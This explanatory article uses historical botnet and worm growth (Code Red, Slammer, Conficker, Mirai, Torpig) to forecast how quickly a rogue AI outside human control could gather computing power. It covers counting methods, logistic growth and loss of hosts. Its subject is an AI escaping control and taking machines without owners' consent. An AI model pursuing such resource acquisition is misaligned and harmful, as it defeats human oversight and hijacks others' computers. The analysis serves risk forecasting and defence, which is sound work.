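# Botnet growth as a guide to how fast a rogue AI could gather computing power

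## What is a botnet, and why compare a rogue AI with one?

A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator controls through malicious software, without the owners' consent. Criminals use botnets to send spam and to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, which is called a denial-of-service attack. Security researchers have counted infected machines for decades, and botnets are now the best-measured cases of software taking over large numbers of other people's computers. This record interests people who forecast AI risks because an AI system outside human control would need computers to run on. It gives some idea of how fast software can take over machines and how long it keeps them.

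### Botnets, worms and hosts

The word "botnet" combines "robot" and "network". NIST's *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, describes criminals who use Trojans (programs disguised as harmless ones) to take control of several users' computers and organise them into a network they can manage remotely. Each machine in the network is a bot. According to IEEE's *Botnet*, an explainer from the engineers' association, a bot carries out the operator's commands in the background while seeming to its owner to work normally. The owner therefore has little reason to look for an infection. Network engineers call any machine on a network a host, and a botnet can include very different hosts, from servers in data centres to television boxes.

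A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without a person running it each time. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, point out that some worms still need help from their victims, such as the many early ones that travelled by email and spread only when somebody opened an attachment. Other worms need no help. The term came into wide use after the Morris worm of 1988. That worm infected an estimated 6,000 systems on the early internet, according to IEEE's *Computer worms*, and prompted the founding of a permanent response centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

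Some worms, such as Storm Worm in 2007 and Mirai in 2016, build a botnet as they spread. Others wipe or encrypt data without giving anyone control of the infected machines. A botnet can also grow without a worm, for instance through the Trojans in NIST's definition.

### Rogue AI

An AI agent is an AI model that developers have equipped with tools, such as a web browser, a memory and the use of a computer, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A rogue AI is an agent that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent must also be pursuing goals of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there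 is no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people might also release such a system on purpose. Whether an agent escaped or was released makes little difference to a forecast of computing power, since it needs the same hardware either way.

By June 2026, nobody had confirmed a case of an AI system outside human control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, developed ways to detect such systems but had no real incident to test them against. They judged that current systems had not fully shown the abilities an agent would need to escape and acquire resources by itself, though the gap was "narrowing rapidly". A forecaster who wants data must therefore get it from something else.

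### What a copy of an AI model needs

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. To run the model, a computer has to hold those numbers in memory and do arithmetic with them for every word the model produces. The computer needs enough memory to run the model at all, and its processing power determines how fast the model runs. In a common format each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 gigabytes of memory just to load.

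That is more than most home computers can offer, but modest by industry standards. In the experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on two H100 chips, a type common in AI data centres, and a 27-billion-parameter model needed only one chip of an older type. Cheaper hardware can also do useful work. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single top-end gaming card, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that small models are more often tuned to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. The strongest open models still do not fit on such a card. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on one card with 32 gigabytes of memory to match GLM 5.2, a leading open model, in roughly 18 months.

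Training a new model takes far more computing power than running an existing one. The first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* likens the cost of training to Microsoft's spending on developing Windows, and the cost of running a model to that of running Windows on a home computer.

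A rogue AI would avoid the larger cost, that of training, because it would already exist as a trained model. It could also use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these models once they have released them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

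What a rogue AI could do at scale would depend on how many copies it could run, and that number would grow roughly in proportion to the hardware it held. In the worked example in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, doubling the computing power for running a model doubles both the number of copies and their total output. Tom Davidson, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. Many newer models do better when they spend more computation on each answer. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that each copy would then need more computing power, so fewer could run at once.

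An agent needs very little hardware of its own if it sends its questions to a model that runs on a company's servers. Bollinger and colleagues regard these requests as the best place to look for a rogue AI, because the most advanced models run at a few cloud providers, which can see the traffic. Such an agent would also depend on a company that could cut it off. The comparison with botnets concerns agents that control the machines they run on.

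### The forecasting question

A count of machines is of little use here without information about what the machines can do. Usable compute is computing power that can run a given AI model at a useful speed. It depends on the model as much as on the hardware, so it can grow at a different rate from the hardware count, even in large companies' data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* list an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

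Converting hardware into a number of AI workers is even harder. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* describes an older method, which divides a company's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain. For OpenAI in 2025, that method gives about 100,000 workers, while Epoch's own method gave about 500 times as many for the same hardware. Any forecast for a rogue AI is subject to this uncertainty, regardless of how the AI gets its machines.

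The question can now be put exactly. How much usable compute could a rogue AI hold after a day, after a month and after a year, allowing for the machines it loses on the way? The answer is a stock, like the balance of a bank account, so a host that the agent gains on the third day and loses on the twentieth adds nothing to the figure for the end of the month. In symbols:

U(t) = [G(t) − L(t)] × c

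Here U(t) is the usable compute at time t, G(t) is the number of hosts gained by then, L(t) is the number lost by then, and c is the average usable compute per host. The average includes every host still held, even those too weak to run the model, which contribute nothing by themselves. Dividing U(t) by the compute one copy of the model needs gives the number of copies.

Forecasters ask about several dates because the chance of stopping such an agent probably changes with time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if AI systems gain control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. Defenders would have to rely on preparations made in advance if a rogue AI could gather a great deal of computing power within a day, but they would have time to find it and organise a response if it needed most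 of a year.

### Starting from past cases

When something has never happened, forecasters often start with similar things that have. Suppose a couple want to know when their new kitchen will be ready. The builder's plan adds up to five weeks, but their neighbours, whose houses are much like theirs, waited between seven and twelve weeks for their kitchens, most of them about nine. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, meaning the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Nine weeks is the anchor, the measured past quantity from which the forecast starts. The couple's own house has old wiring that has to come out first, so they add two weeks and plan for eleven. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work lies behind the method, found that people who reason only from their plan tend to underestimate time and cost.

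Halstead and Righetti used much the same procedure for worms. They briefed cybersecurity experts and practised forecasters on data-damaging worms, then asked for estimates, first assuming that AI improved no further and then assuming that AI could help moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful kind of attack code. The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under the second assumption. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, so the figures are a guide to the order of magnitude at best.

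A well-known drawback of anchors is that people stay too close to the first number they hear, so Halstead and Righetti left their own probabilities out of the briefing. Choosing a reference class is also difficult, because any new case belongs to many classes. A rogue AI would be both unwanted software and a fast-growing user of computing power, and the histories of malware and cloud computing would lead to very different forecasts.

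### The case for botnets

Botnets are a reasonable starting point, partly because there have been so many of them and of the related programs called worms. Halstead and Righetti report that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. That range covers about four orders of magnitude, so an average is nearly meaningless. But with so many cases, a forecaster can see what an ordinary one looks like and how rare the largest are, which a single famous example couldn't show.

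Botnets also grow on machines whose owners never agreed to take part. Estimates of how many copies an AI company could run, by contrast, start from a data centre that the company already controls. An agent that took machines without permission would start with little or no computing power, and its growth would depend on how many machines it could infect.

The third reason is that defenders fight back. They clean infected hosts and repair the flaws that let the software in, and police and technology companies go after the operators. The measured size of a botnet already reflects some of the resulting losses, which a forecast based only on how fast software can copy itself would leave out.

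The record of botnet growth covers only one route to computing power. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* both point to another, in which an AI acquires money and could use it to rent machines.

Botnets can supply several of the quantities needed to forecast how fast a rogue AI could gather computing power. The growth rate matters most for the first day. Researchers often give it as a doubling time, the time in which the number of infected hosts doubles. This figure is easy to misuse, because a botnet that doubled every hour would grow almost 17-million-fold in 24 hours, and real botnets run out of hosts they can infect long before they grow that much. Peak size, the largest number of hosts a botnet held at one time, is therefore more useful for forecasting the first month. The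 rate of decline becomes important for a forecast a year ahead, because a botnet that loses hosts faster than it finds new ones may have few left by then, however large it once was.

The fourth quantity, computation per machine (c in the formula), is the hardest to estimate from the botnet record. Sending spam or flooding a website takes very little processing power, so a botnet's operator could use machines too weak to help run an AI model.

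## How is a botnet counted, and how reliable are the counts?

Growth rates, peak sizes and rates of decline are all based on counts of infected machines. Outsiders can rarely count the machines directly, so they record the traffic the machines send. Often they can tell the machines apart only by internet address, the number that networks use to deliver data to a machine. Counting addresses is a poor way to count machines, and published estimates of the same botnet's size can differ tenfold or more.

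### The main methods

A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that no machine uses. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send data there, so the telescope can detect a worm that looks for victims by trying addresses at random. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues used a telescope of 4.7 million addresses to follow Mirai, the worm that built a botnet out of cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016. They could recognize Mirai's probes because a number that is normally random always matched the address the probe was going to. The researchers recorded 116.2 billion such packets of data in seven months, compared with about 86 expected by chance.

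Few botnets are so easy to recognise, and a telescope misses any botnet that doesn't scan at random. It also only receives traffic, so it cannot check that a sender's address is genuine. GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning across the internet, found 242,000 addresses that appeared to be in Hong Kong but had never completed the two-way exchange that opens a normal connection, compared with 702 that had. Senders can forge an address if they don't need a reply, so a passive count could include many machines that do not exist.

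Other botnets have hosts that regularly contact a server for instructions. If defenders take control of the domain name that the hosts look up, the hosts contact the defenders' server instead, which is called a sinkhole. The best-known sinkholes were set up for Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied almost six years of logs from these sinkholes and concluded that they covered most infected machines. Some machines were missing because a sinkhole was out of service, because its owner never handed over the logs, or because a firewall kept the machine from reaching it. Sinkholes are less effective for counting hosts that pass instructions to each other. In April 2009 a new version of Conficker began to work mainly this way, and Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong*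 reported that the researchers tracking it would probably need a new way of counting.

In an internet-wide scan, researchers contact every address and record the responses. Researchers studying Mirai used such scans to learn what kinds of devices it had infected. One scan often took more than 24 hours, so a device could change its address and be counted twice, and Mirai shut down some of the services that the scanner looked for. The researchers therefore used the scans only to compare the shares of different kinds of device, not to estimate a total. They could identify the type or maker of the device in only 31.5 percent of the responses.

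Decoy machines, or honeypots, look like easy targets and record what attackers try to install. They are better for studying malware than for counting infected machines, because a decoy detects only the machines that happen to find it. The Mirai team's decoys logged connections from only 54,000 addresses in about four months, compared with the millions that the telescope recorded. But they also captured 141 different Mirai programs, which let the team see how the malware was changing.

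### From addresses to machines

Internet providers often change a customer's address. This address churn makes one infected host look like many over time. The telescope recorded Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses in seven months, yet Antonakakis and colleagues put the botnet's peak at about 600,000 devices. That is roughly 90 addresses for every device infected at the peak. To get the lower figure, the team counted the hosts that were scanning at the start of each hour and dropped an address once it had been silent for 20 minutes, a period in which few devices change address.

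Dividing other botnets' address counts by 90 would be a mistake. Some of the 55.4 million addresses belonged to devices that Mirai infected before or after the peak, so churn explains only part of the gap. The ratio also depends on how long researchers watch. In Conficker's logs for February 2011, Asghari and colleagues found that the cumulative number of addresses was still rising between the sixth and seventh day, although the daily number was stable. Most of the apparently new hosts were old ones with new addresses.

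Measuring the error directly requires a botnet in which each machine sends an identifier. In Torpig, which stole bank details from Windows computers, the identifier was derived from the machine's hard disk. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes a sinkhole that received all of Torpig's traffic for ten days early in 2009. The traffic came from 1,247,642 addresses but only 182,800 machines, or 6.8 addresses per machine. The machine count separates machines that shared an identifier and excludes 114 that probably belonged to other researchers or curious outsiders.

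Countries differed widely from this average. The United States had 2.9 addresses per infected machine and Germany had 13.3, because German providers reassigned addresses far more often. A ranking by address would have put Germany well ahead, although the United States had more than twice as many infected machines. One machine used 694 addresses in the ten days.

Counting addresses can also miss machines, because the computers in a home or office often share one public address. Stone-Gross and colleagues identified 9,336 infected machines behind 2,753 addresses, so an address count would have missed more than two-thirds of the machines on those networks. For Torpig as a whole, churn had a much larger effect on the count.

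Within any one hour, Torpig had only about 1.3 percent more addresses than machines, because its hosts reported every 20 minutes and seldom changed address between reports. Over a whole day, it had 36.5 percent more. This is good support for the hourly method behind Mirai's 600,000, though the Mirai team had no identifiers to check its count against and would have counted two devices behind one address as one.

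### Three meanings of size

Even with a perfect way to count machines, researchers would have to decide which ones to include. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)*, Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues (2007) argued that estimates conflicted mainly because nobody had properly defined "botnet size". They distinguished a botnet's footprint, all the machines it has ever infected, from its live population, the machines connected to the operator's server at the same moment.

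A botnet's footprint can be far larger than its live population. Rajab and colleagues tracked botnets that took their orders in online chat channels, and reported footprints of more than 100,000 machines but live populations that were normally a few thousand. The live populations were smaller because the operators' servers could handle only so many connections and machines kept joining and leaving. Counting identifiers instead of addresses did not make the footprints reliable. The largest footprint was over 450,000 by identifier and about 100,000 by address, whereas Torpig's was larger by address. The identifiers were chat nicknames, which were not tied to particular machines as Torpig's identifiers were.

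Torpig's live population was typically about 49,000, a little over a quarter of its ten-day footprint. The live population rose and fell with the working day, peaking at 9 a.m. Pacific time, when many computers in both Europe and the United States were on.

A third count covers only the machines that carry out the operator's commands. An infected machine can be on and connected and still be of no use to the operator. For example, companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group to keep the Conficker worm's author from using the internet names that infected machines looked for, by registering or blocking those names first. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, the author still updated nearly a million machines to a new version. Millions of others stayed infected, but the author could not reach them.

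Mirai's total of 600,000 devices has a similar problem, because one person did not control them all. Its source code became public in September 2016, and rival operators were soon running their own versions. Counts taken from attacks are lower. Google's logs of a one-minute attack in September contained 158,800 addresses, and the internet company Dyn's logs of an attack in October contained 107,500.

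A forecast of usable compute needs the third count. In the formula from the previous section, a footprint corresponds to G(t), the hosts gained, without subtracting L(t), the hosts lost. The live population is closer to G(t) − L(t), but it equals the number of useful machines only if all of them carry out commands. For work that has to run around the clock, the lowest live population of the day matters more than the peak. A forecaster who took Torpig's address total as its size would start with a figure about 25 times its typical live population.

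### The size of Conficker

In January 2009 the security company F-Secure was logging about 350,000 addresses a day at its sinkhole for the Conficker worm, also called Downadup, yet it announced almost 9 million infections. *Calculating the Size of the Downadup Outbreak* (Toni, 2009), a post on the company's blog, explains the method. Each infected machine reported how many others it had infected since it last restarted, and F-Secure added up the highest number from each sender. Toni considered the total very conservative because the counter didn't include infections spread through USB sticks and shared folders.

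Some readers doubted the figure, and one suggested that the worm's author might have rigged the counter to impress paying customers. A simpler objection is that the total could only rise. It could count a machine twice if it was cleaned and reinfected, and it still included machines that had been cleaned for good. A week later, on the same blog, Sean (2009) acknowledged in *Where is Downadup?* that repeat infections might be inflating the figure. By then the sinkhole was recording just over a million addresses in a day.

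David Harley of ESET, a rival antivirus company, thought even 9 million sounded high. Harley (2009), in *Conficker statistics*, found estimates of 1 to 1.5 million more plausible. His own range, given half in jest, was 1 million to 50 million, and he added that the number could be higher or lower than that.

Researchers still disagreed after months of studying the outbreak. In spring 2009, work by IBM and the network company OpenDNS suggested that as many as 4 percent of all PCs might have the worm. The Working Group then published a count of 4.6 million addresses, which implied a much lower share. Andre DiMino, one of its members, told Computerwoche that the true number of machines could be higher or lower, because some home users appeared under several addresses and many company machines shared one. IBM's Holly Stewart said of the true number, "we don't know." The security company Kaspersky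 found only 200,652 addresses in 24 hours on the network through which the newest version passed its updates, but one of its researchers, quoted in eWeek's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises*, warned that this was one part of a botnet still in the millions.

The highest figure came from two academics, Shin and Gu (2010), who collected 24.9 million addresses from sinkhole data over eight days in January 2010 and described them in *Conficker and Beyond* as almost 25 million victims. They said the number might not be exact, but cited the Torpig study for a "slight difference" between addresses and infected hosts, when that study had found nearly seven addresses per host over a similar period. Counting for longer gives even less believable totals. The logs that Asghari and colleagues used contain 223 million addresses for 2009 alone, so they worked with the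 number of addresses per hour.

The Rendon Group gives a range of 5 to 13 million computers for the end of 2009, based on about 6 million addresses. The range is wide, but it is probably the most useful published one for a forecaster because it allows for errors in both directions. The same review mentions F-Secure's estimate of 15 million at the peak, which other researchers considered too high.

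### The dispute over Eleven11bot

In 2025 the dispute was over whether the counted devices were infected at all. On February 28, Nokia's Deepfield team reported that Eleven11bot, a botnet of roughly 30,000 devices, mostly security cameras and video recorders, was flooding its targets with traffic. Within days, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation had scanned the internet and found about 86,400 infected devices, according to SecurityWeek.

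The next day, GreyNoise's *Key Clarifications on Eleven11bot* (2025) put the likely number of infected devices below 5,000. GreyNoise explained that the response scanners had treated as a sign of infection was a normal feature of the remote-management software on devices with HiSilicon chips. Many of the 86,400 devices were apparently working normally. Shadowserver added a note to its *Compromised IoT Report* (2025) saying it had suspended Eleven11bot reporting until it understood the problem better.

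Nokia stood by its figure of 30,000. Its researcher Jérôme Meyer told Cybersecurity Dive that the number came directly from attack data, which the team had combined with its own scans of the devices. GreyNoise, which had based its estimate partly on how many of the vulnerable devices were in use, conceded that the real total could be higher. The two companies' figures still differed sixfold. Nokia's method is closer to what a compute forecast needs, because a device that joins an attack is evidently under someone's control.

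A similar correction had followed in 2017, after researchers said malware called Reaper had infected more than a million organisations. Krebs on Security reported that Arbor Networks, a company that defends against denial-of-service attacks, estimated the botnet's size at 10,000 to 20,000 devices.

### Who publishes the figures

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell protection against botnets and so benefit when the threat looks large. The European Union's network security agency, ENISA, warned in 2011 that reported botnet sizes were unreliable because there was "a lot of incentive to exaggerate", according to eWeek's *Botnet Sizes Exaggerated to Gain More Funding for Defenses*. Companies also tend to use whatever data they have. Ollmann complained in *Size matters* that antivirus vendors usually extrapolate a botnet's size from infections on individual machines. Harley, at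 ESET, made a similar point about his own company's data, which mostly recorded malware that its software had blocked before infection.

The disputes over Conficker and Eleven11bot offer little evidence of deliberate inflation, however. F-Secure explained its method and later admitted a weakness in it. The largest count of Eleven11bot came from a non-profit, and the largest count of Conficker "victims" from a university. Commercial rivals made many of the corrections, with ESET correcting F-Secure and GreyNoise correcting Shadowserver. But competing firms do not always agree. Network Computing's *Flashback Shows Need For Better Botnet Measurements* describes a Mac botnet that security firms put at anywhere from just over half a million to a million machines on the same day.

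News coverage may favour large numbers even when researchers are careful. Warner (2009) noted that F-Secure was the source for nearly all of the thousands of reports on Conficker that January. In five days, the number of infections in headlines rose from 1.1 million to 10 million, and the figure looked better supported than it was because so many outlets repeated it.

Someone who rents out a botnet wants customers to think it is large, which is why F-Secure's readers distrusted a counter that the Conficker worm's author had written. But a large botnet also attracts defenders, which gives its operator a reason to hide its size. According to the Rendon Group's review, the attention Conficker received may have scared its author away from using it.

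Police have an incentive to report large figures when they announce a success, but they can also get better evidence than anyone else. In November 2025 they obtained the databases of the operators behind Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords and other data. Shadowserver's *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2025) counted more than 525,000 infections in them. The records run from March to November, so the figure is a footprint, and the operators could have controlled far fewer machines on any one day.

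## How fast did self-spreading worms and botnets grow?

Slammer, a worm released in 2003, at first doubled its number of infected hosts within seconds, while the Mirai botnet initially took a little over an hour to double. Both soon slowed, and Slammer's known total was only slightly larger than the number of hosts Mirai had infected after 20 hours. A worm's initial growth rate and its eventual size are separate quantities, and a short equation relates them.

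### The logistic equation

Epidemiologists have long used the logistic equation for diseases that spread through a limited population. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied it to Code Red, a worm that infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here t is the time in hours, and a is the fraction of vulnerable hosts (those the worm can infect) that are infected, from 0 to 1. If there are N vulnerable hosts, N × a of them are infected. K is the number of hosts that each infected host infects per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable host is still uninfected. The left-hand side, da/dt, is the rate at which the infected fraction rises.

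The factor (1 − a) is the share of vulnerable hosts that are still uninfected. An infected host infects K others per hour at the start but only K(1 − a) per hour later, because some of the hosts it reaches already have the worm. Multiplying K(1 − a) by a, the infected share, gives the rate at which that share grows.

Early on, a is tiny and (1 − a) is very close to 1, so growth is almost exactly exponential. The doubling time is then (ln 2)/K, or about 0.693/K. Staniford and colleagues found that a K of 1.8 per hour fitted the July outbreak of Code Red. This gives a doubling time of 0.385 hours, or about 23 minutes.

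Growth levels off as the uninfected share of the population, (1 − a), shrinks. With a K of 1.8, each infected host infects 1.8 others an hour at first, 0.9 an hour when the worm has half the population, and 0.18 an hour when it has 90 percent. The outbreak as a whole adds hosts fastest at the halfway point, when it gains K × N / 4 an hour. For a population (N) of 360,000, roughly the number that Code Red is known to have infected, that is 2,700 hosts a minute. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, measured a peak of just over 2,000 a minute, which is a good match for such a simple equation, although they lost their most detailed data at about that moment.

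The solution of the equation is an S-shaped curve:

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

T is the time at which the worm has infected half the population. Infection climbs from 10 to 90 percent in just over six doubling times, however many hosts there are. With the same K, a worm needs only about one more doubling time to fill a population twice as large.

Staniford and colleagues simplified their model by treating N as fixed, although owners were repairing their machines and switching them off during the outbreak. They also gave every infected host the same K, whatever its speed or internet connection, and assumed that infected hosts stayed infected. Their curve therefore describes only the hosts gained, G(t), in the formula for usable compute, and not the hosts lost, L(t). Other researchers later allowed for repairs and a falling K, and matched the Code Red data more closely.

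### Code Red's two outbreaks

Code Red is a useful test of the equation because the same worm spread twice. It began to spread widely at about 10:00 UTC on July 19, 2001, and grew exponentially from about 11:00 to 16:30. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading at midnight. Moore and colleagues recorded more than 359,000 infected addresses in those less than 14 hours. Growth had slowed before the worm stopped. Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had found most of the hosts it would ever find, and Moore and colleagues thought it would have infected some more if it had kept running.

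The worm survived on a few infected machines with inaccurate clocks and spread again on August 1, with K at only about 0.7 per hour. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues attributed the change to a smaller vulnerable population. An infected host takes longer to find a vulnerable one when there are fewer of them. The ratio of the two rates implied that the population was a little under 40 percent of its July size.

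The count of infected machines fell much less. Moore and colleagues recorded about 275,000 addresses in the August outbreak by midnight, 77 percent of the July figure. They also thought that repairs had probably reduced the number of vulnerable hosts, but the growth rate had suggested a reduction more than twice as large as this 23 percent drop. Both counts covered a single day, so address churn is unlikely to explain much of the difference. This suggests that a worm's speed is a poor guide to its eventual size.

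During an outbreak, though, speed is easier to measure than final size. On the day Code Red returned, Staniford (2001) reported in *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, a post to a security mailing list, that he had estimated the spread rate fairly accurately before growth showed any sign of levelling off. He could not have estimated the final size from the same early data, because for a given spread rate K, the exponential part of the curve has the same shape whether the population is 100,000 or 100 million.

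### The measured growth rates

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives doubling times for Slammer and Code Red. Antonakakis and colleagues give doubling times for Mirai and, citing earlier measurements, for Blaster, a worm that infected Windows computers in August 2003. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) reports hourly counts for Conficker but no doubling time.

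| Worm or botnet | Early doubling time, as published | Hosts reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, January 2003 | 8.5 seconds | At least 75,000 | Over 90 percent of vulnerable hosts within 10 minutes |
| Blaster, August 2003 | 9 minutes | About 106,000 addresses | 24 hours |
| Code Red, July 2001 | About 37 minutes | More than 359,000 addresses | Under 14 hours |
| Conficker, November 2008 | Not reported | 114,911 addresses in one hour | About 16 hours |
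| Mirai, August 2016 | 75 or 76 minutes | 64,500 | 20 hours |

The published doubling times for Slammer and Code Red are probably too long. Moore and colleagues estimated that each host with Slammer at first infected about 7 others a minute, which they described as equivalent to doubling every 8.5 seconds. But if K is that infection rate, 8.5 seconds is 1/K, the time in which an exponentially growing population multiplies by about 2.7. The doubling time is (ln 2)/K, or about 6 seconds. Code Red's 37 minutes also seems to be 1/K. The growth curve in *Code-Red* has a K of about 1.6 per hour, which gives a 1/K of 37.5 minutes and a doubling time of 26 minutes. The table keeps the published figures because later papers repeat them, but anyone who uses them as doubling times in an exponential formula will get growth that is too slow.

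Slammer departed from the logistic curve after about three minutes, when its growth slowed because many networks had no capacity left for its traffic. It took up to ten minutes to infect 90 percent of the vulnerable hosts. At the published rate, one infected host would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The total of 75,000 is a minimum, because Moore, Paxson and colleagues recorded 74,856 addresses in the first half-hour but could not observe every infected machine (*Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003). They also could not tell when each machine had become infected, only when it first contacted the addresses they were monitoring.

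Blaster's fast growth lasted a few hours. The number of addresses active in any one hour peaked at nearly 15,000 and began to fall within eight hours of the outbreak. Starting from one host and doubling every nine minutes, the worm would have reached that peak in about two hours. The table's total for Blaster may be much too low, since Microsoft later reported that its removal tool had helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004.

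These five cases show little sign that faster worms end up larger. Slammer's published doubling time was more than 500 times shorter than Mirai's, yet its known total was only slightly above the number of devices Mirai had infected after 20 hours. Code Red infected nearly five times as many known hosts as Slammer, at a pace Moore and colleagues called "leisurely". A short doubling time therefore does not guarantee a large botnet, though five cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly when researchers counted them in different ways.

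### Conficker's growth in steps

Conficker began to spread on November 21, 2008. Aben tracked it with a network telescope at the University of California, San Diego. In late October, the telescope had been receiving the kind of traffic Conficker produces from 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour. On the first day of the outbreak, the number followed an S-shaped curve and reached 114,911 between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC. The outbreak's busiest hour before a new version appeared came ten days later, when the number was 145,586, only 27 percent higher. Most of the growth in this period therefore took place on the first day.

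Aben also searched for the first infected machine and found a likely candidate at 01:44 UTC on November 21. If the worm spread from that machine to about 115,000 by early evening, its average doubling time was a little under an hour. The starting point is uncertain because the filter that picked out this machine also rejected 80 percent of the traffic, most of which probably came from Conficker.

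The telescope recorded another rise from December 29, about when Conficker B, a rewritten version, was first reported. This version could reach machines that the original, Conficker A, could not. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker’s Logic and Rendezvous Points*, had found about 1.5 million infected addresses by the end of December. By late January their running totals were 4.7 million addresses for Conficker A and 6.7 million for Conficker B. Far fewer were active at once, with under 1 million for A and under 3 million for B in early February. Porras and colleagues thought Conficker B's additional ways of spreading might explain much of its success.

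Press figures showed much steeper growth in January. The Register (2009) reported F-Secure's estimates of 2.4 million infected machines on January 13, 9 million on January 16 and 10 million on January 23. The estimate doubled about every 38 hours between the first two dates, but over the next week its growth slowed to a doubling time of about a month and a half. F-Secure stressed that the latest figure was an educated guess at best, and Porras and colleagues judged that the press figures from this period were probably too high. Even so, both sets of figures are consistent with a second burst of growth that slowed by late January.

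After that, Conficker's size changed much less. Internet News' *Researchers* reports Conficker Working Group data showing over 5.5 million active addresses on July 24, 2009. The Rendon Group's review gives about 6 million for the end of that year. A forecast that extended the mid-January growth rate by even a few weeks would have exceeded the number of computers in the world.

Conficker had room to grow because many owners had not patched their machines. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on October 23, 2008, about a month before the worm appeared, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. The number of vulnerable machines therefore depended on owners' habits as well as on the flaw, and no one could have inferred those habits from the worm's early growth rate.

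### Mirai's first day

Mirai emerged at 04:37 UTC on August 1, 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues found 834 infected devices active within the first minute and 11,000 within ten minutes. After 20 hours the botnet had infected 64,500. In *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, team member Bursztein puts the total at over 65,000 by the end of the first day. The team's paper gives the doubling time for these early hours as 75 minutes in its text and 76 minutes in one of its charts.

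Suppose a forecaster had known only the number of devices in the first minute and the doubling time of 76 minutes. Twenty hours are 1,200 minutes, or about 15.8 doubling times. Exponential growth would have given:

834 × 2^(1,200/76) ≈ 47 million devices

The observed figure of 64,500 is about 730 times smaller. The calculation is also sensitive to its inputs. A doubling time of 75 minutes instead of 76 raises the result to about 55 million. Starting from the 11,000 devices at minute ten raises it to about 570 million, so a forecaster using a more recent count would have been even further off.

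Between minute 10 and hour 20, Mirai grew by a factor of 5.9, or about two and a half doublings, so its average doubling time was nearly 8 hours. In the preceding nine minutes it had been about two and a half minutes. No single doubling time describes the whole day, and the published figure of 76 minutes lies between these two.

A shortage of vulnerable hosts does not seem to explain the slowdown. The botnet levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, so after 20 hours it had reached at most about a third of its later size. With a population of 300,000 and the same starting point and doubling time, the logistic equation predicts about 298,000 infected devices at hour 20, which is still more than four times the actual number.

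Either K fell during the day, or Mirai could infect fewer devices on August 1 than it could later. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the infected devices' weak hardware and slow connections may have held back Mirai's early growth, and these may also have slowed it later in the day. There is also some evidence that the set of devices Mirai could infect changed. During another period of rapid growth in mid-September, consumer routers made by ASUS, Netgear and Zhone replaced other devices among the 20 most common types of infected device.

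In September, Mirai grew in nearly all the networks where it was already present, and it grew most in Telefónica Colombia's. On September 21, Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5 percent of the infected devices. The size of the botnet then changed little for about two months. Restarting a device removed Mirai from it, so during this plateau the botnet was gaining devices about as fast as it lost them. The number of vulnerable devices was therefore probably larger than the number infected at any one time.

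### The early rate or the ceiling

For forecasts more than a few hours ahead, the ceiling (the level at which growth stops) is much more informative than the early growth rate. This was true even on Mirai's first day, when the botnet was still far below its later plateau of 200,000 to 300,000. Using that plateau as the forecast for hour 20 would have been wrong by a factor of three to five, while the forecast from the early doubling time was wrong by a factor of 730.

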